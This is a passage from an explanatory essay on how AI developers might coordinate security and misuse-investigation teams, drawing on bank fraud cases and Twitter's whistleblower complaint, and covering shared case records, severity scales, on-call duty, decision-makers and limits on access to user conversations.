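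Zelvin also thought the teams judged success differently, with cybersecurity staff looking at whether a breach had occurred and fraud staff at whether losses had fallen. Larry Trittschuh, another speaker, described an example of the friction this causes. His team used shared telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and registration patterns to find accounts it believed criminals had opened. The fraud team reviewed the list and saw no fraud. Trittschuh's team replied that this was the point, since the bank could close the accounts before anyone used them.

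The most encouraging example comes from *Leveling Up* (2025), a guide by FS-ISAC, an industry body through which financial companies share threat information. Criminals were attacking business customers' accounts at one bank up to ten times a day, and each successful attack cost a client a six- or seven-figure sum. The fraud team could see the criminals adding users to an account and wiring money out, but not how they had got in. The cybersecurity team searched its logs and outside reports, and ruled out a corrupt employee and a compromised supplier. Together the two teams traced the attacks to malicious advertisements on search engines. The bank worked with the search companies and moved some of its marketing budget to counter the advertisements. The criminals did not succeed again for eight months.

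The two teams did this without merging. They used a five-phase description of fraud, similar to the kill chain, and each filled in the phases it knew. However, FS-ISAC was promoting its own method, using one unnamed bank as its example, and the criminals may have moved to other banks.

Broader evidence is less favourable. John Horn of Datos Insights interviewed 12 risk executives who serve US financial institutions at length, and concluded that most attempts to combine cybersecurity and fraud work "have not yielded major business benefits". His firm sells advice on doing it better, so it has a reason to find the existing attempts disappointing. A survey of mid-sized US banks and credit unions in American Banker's *Fraud & AML*, which is sponsored material, found that over 90% had begun or planned to consolidate fraud and anti-money-laundering work. Some reported savings of more than $5 million,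 but that doesn't show they stopped more crime.

These findings are compatible, because two teams can cooperate very well on an expensive attack that both want to stop, then go back to separate systems for everything else. AI developers will probably find routine cooperation harder than banks do. A robbed customer calls the bank, and the bank can count the missing money, but the retired man doesn't know that the AI developer has anything to do with his loss.

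### What the teams have to share

However the teams are arranged, their investigators need to share case records, account identifiers, a severity scale, on-call duty and one named decision-maker. This list is an inference from the failures at Twitter and the banks, and nobody has tested all five together.

Suppose the accounting firm in the bank case reports its stolen password to the AI developer's security team, which resets the password and closes the case. An hour later, the misuse team finds the telephone script aimed at the retired man. If both teams shared a single **case record**, the misuse investigator would see at once that the accounting firm's account was part of the same fraud, what security had already done and who should act next.

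The record works only if both teams write down account identifiers the same way. If security lists an e-mail address and the misuse team lists a customer number, software can't match them. Payment cards, telephone numbers and devices are especially useful because they can connect accounts that have different names.

The severity scale has to count harm to anyone. Security might reasonably treat a case involving one small firm's password as minor, but the same case is urgent for the retired man. When the teams disagree, the case should keep the higher rating until somebody has looked into it.

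**On-call duty** can rotate between departments, but whoever answers at night needs permission to freeze an account, a way to wake a specialist from the other team, and to know who may contact a bank or the police. If the people on call could only pass on messages, most of the time before the courier arrives would be lost.

The **named decision-maker** settles arguments such as whether to watch the linked accounts or close them. This is the hardest item to arrange across departments. Two team leaders can agree on a form or a rota, but neither can give orders to the other, and the first manager above both may be the chief executive. A company with investigating teams in two departments, as OpenAI has, would need to choose someone in advance for each type of case and tell both teams that the choice is binding. The same person could decide when engineers must put an investigator's request ahead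 of their other work. Nobody seems to have made that decision at Twitter.

Separate teams can work together without every investigator reading every conversation. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and each additional employee with access could snoop, be careless or take a bribe. According to Zatko's complaint, every engineer at Twitter had some form of critical access to the live systems. He told the Senate committee that Twitter would generally have had no way of knowing if an employee looked at users' data improperly. Twitter said it had rules about who could use its systems, but a company cannot enforce such rules without records of who looked at what.

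An AI developer could limit the shared record to the identifiers, the severity, the actions taken and the case owner's name. Opening the conversations would require a separate permission, and the system would log who opened them and why. Software could alert an investigator that a payment card also appears in another case without showing either customer's messages.

Labels can also limit how widely people share information. US government agencies use the Traffic Light Protocol to label the threat warnings they send to companies. Zatko told the senators that red means no sharing, amber allows sharing within the company, and green allows sharing with relevant businesses in the industry. To his knowledge, Twitter kept no list of the employees who received these warnings, so it could not have checked whether they obeyed the labels.

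When access is tightly limited, an investigator who sees only a card number may miss what the conversation would have made obvious. In an emergency, the person on call should be able to open the conversation immediately and justify doing so the next day to someone outside the investigation.
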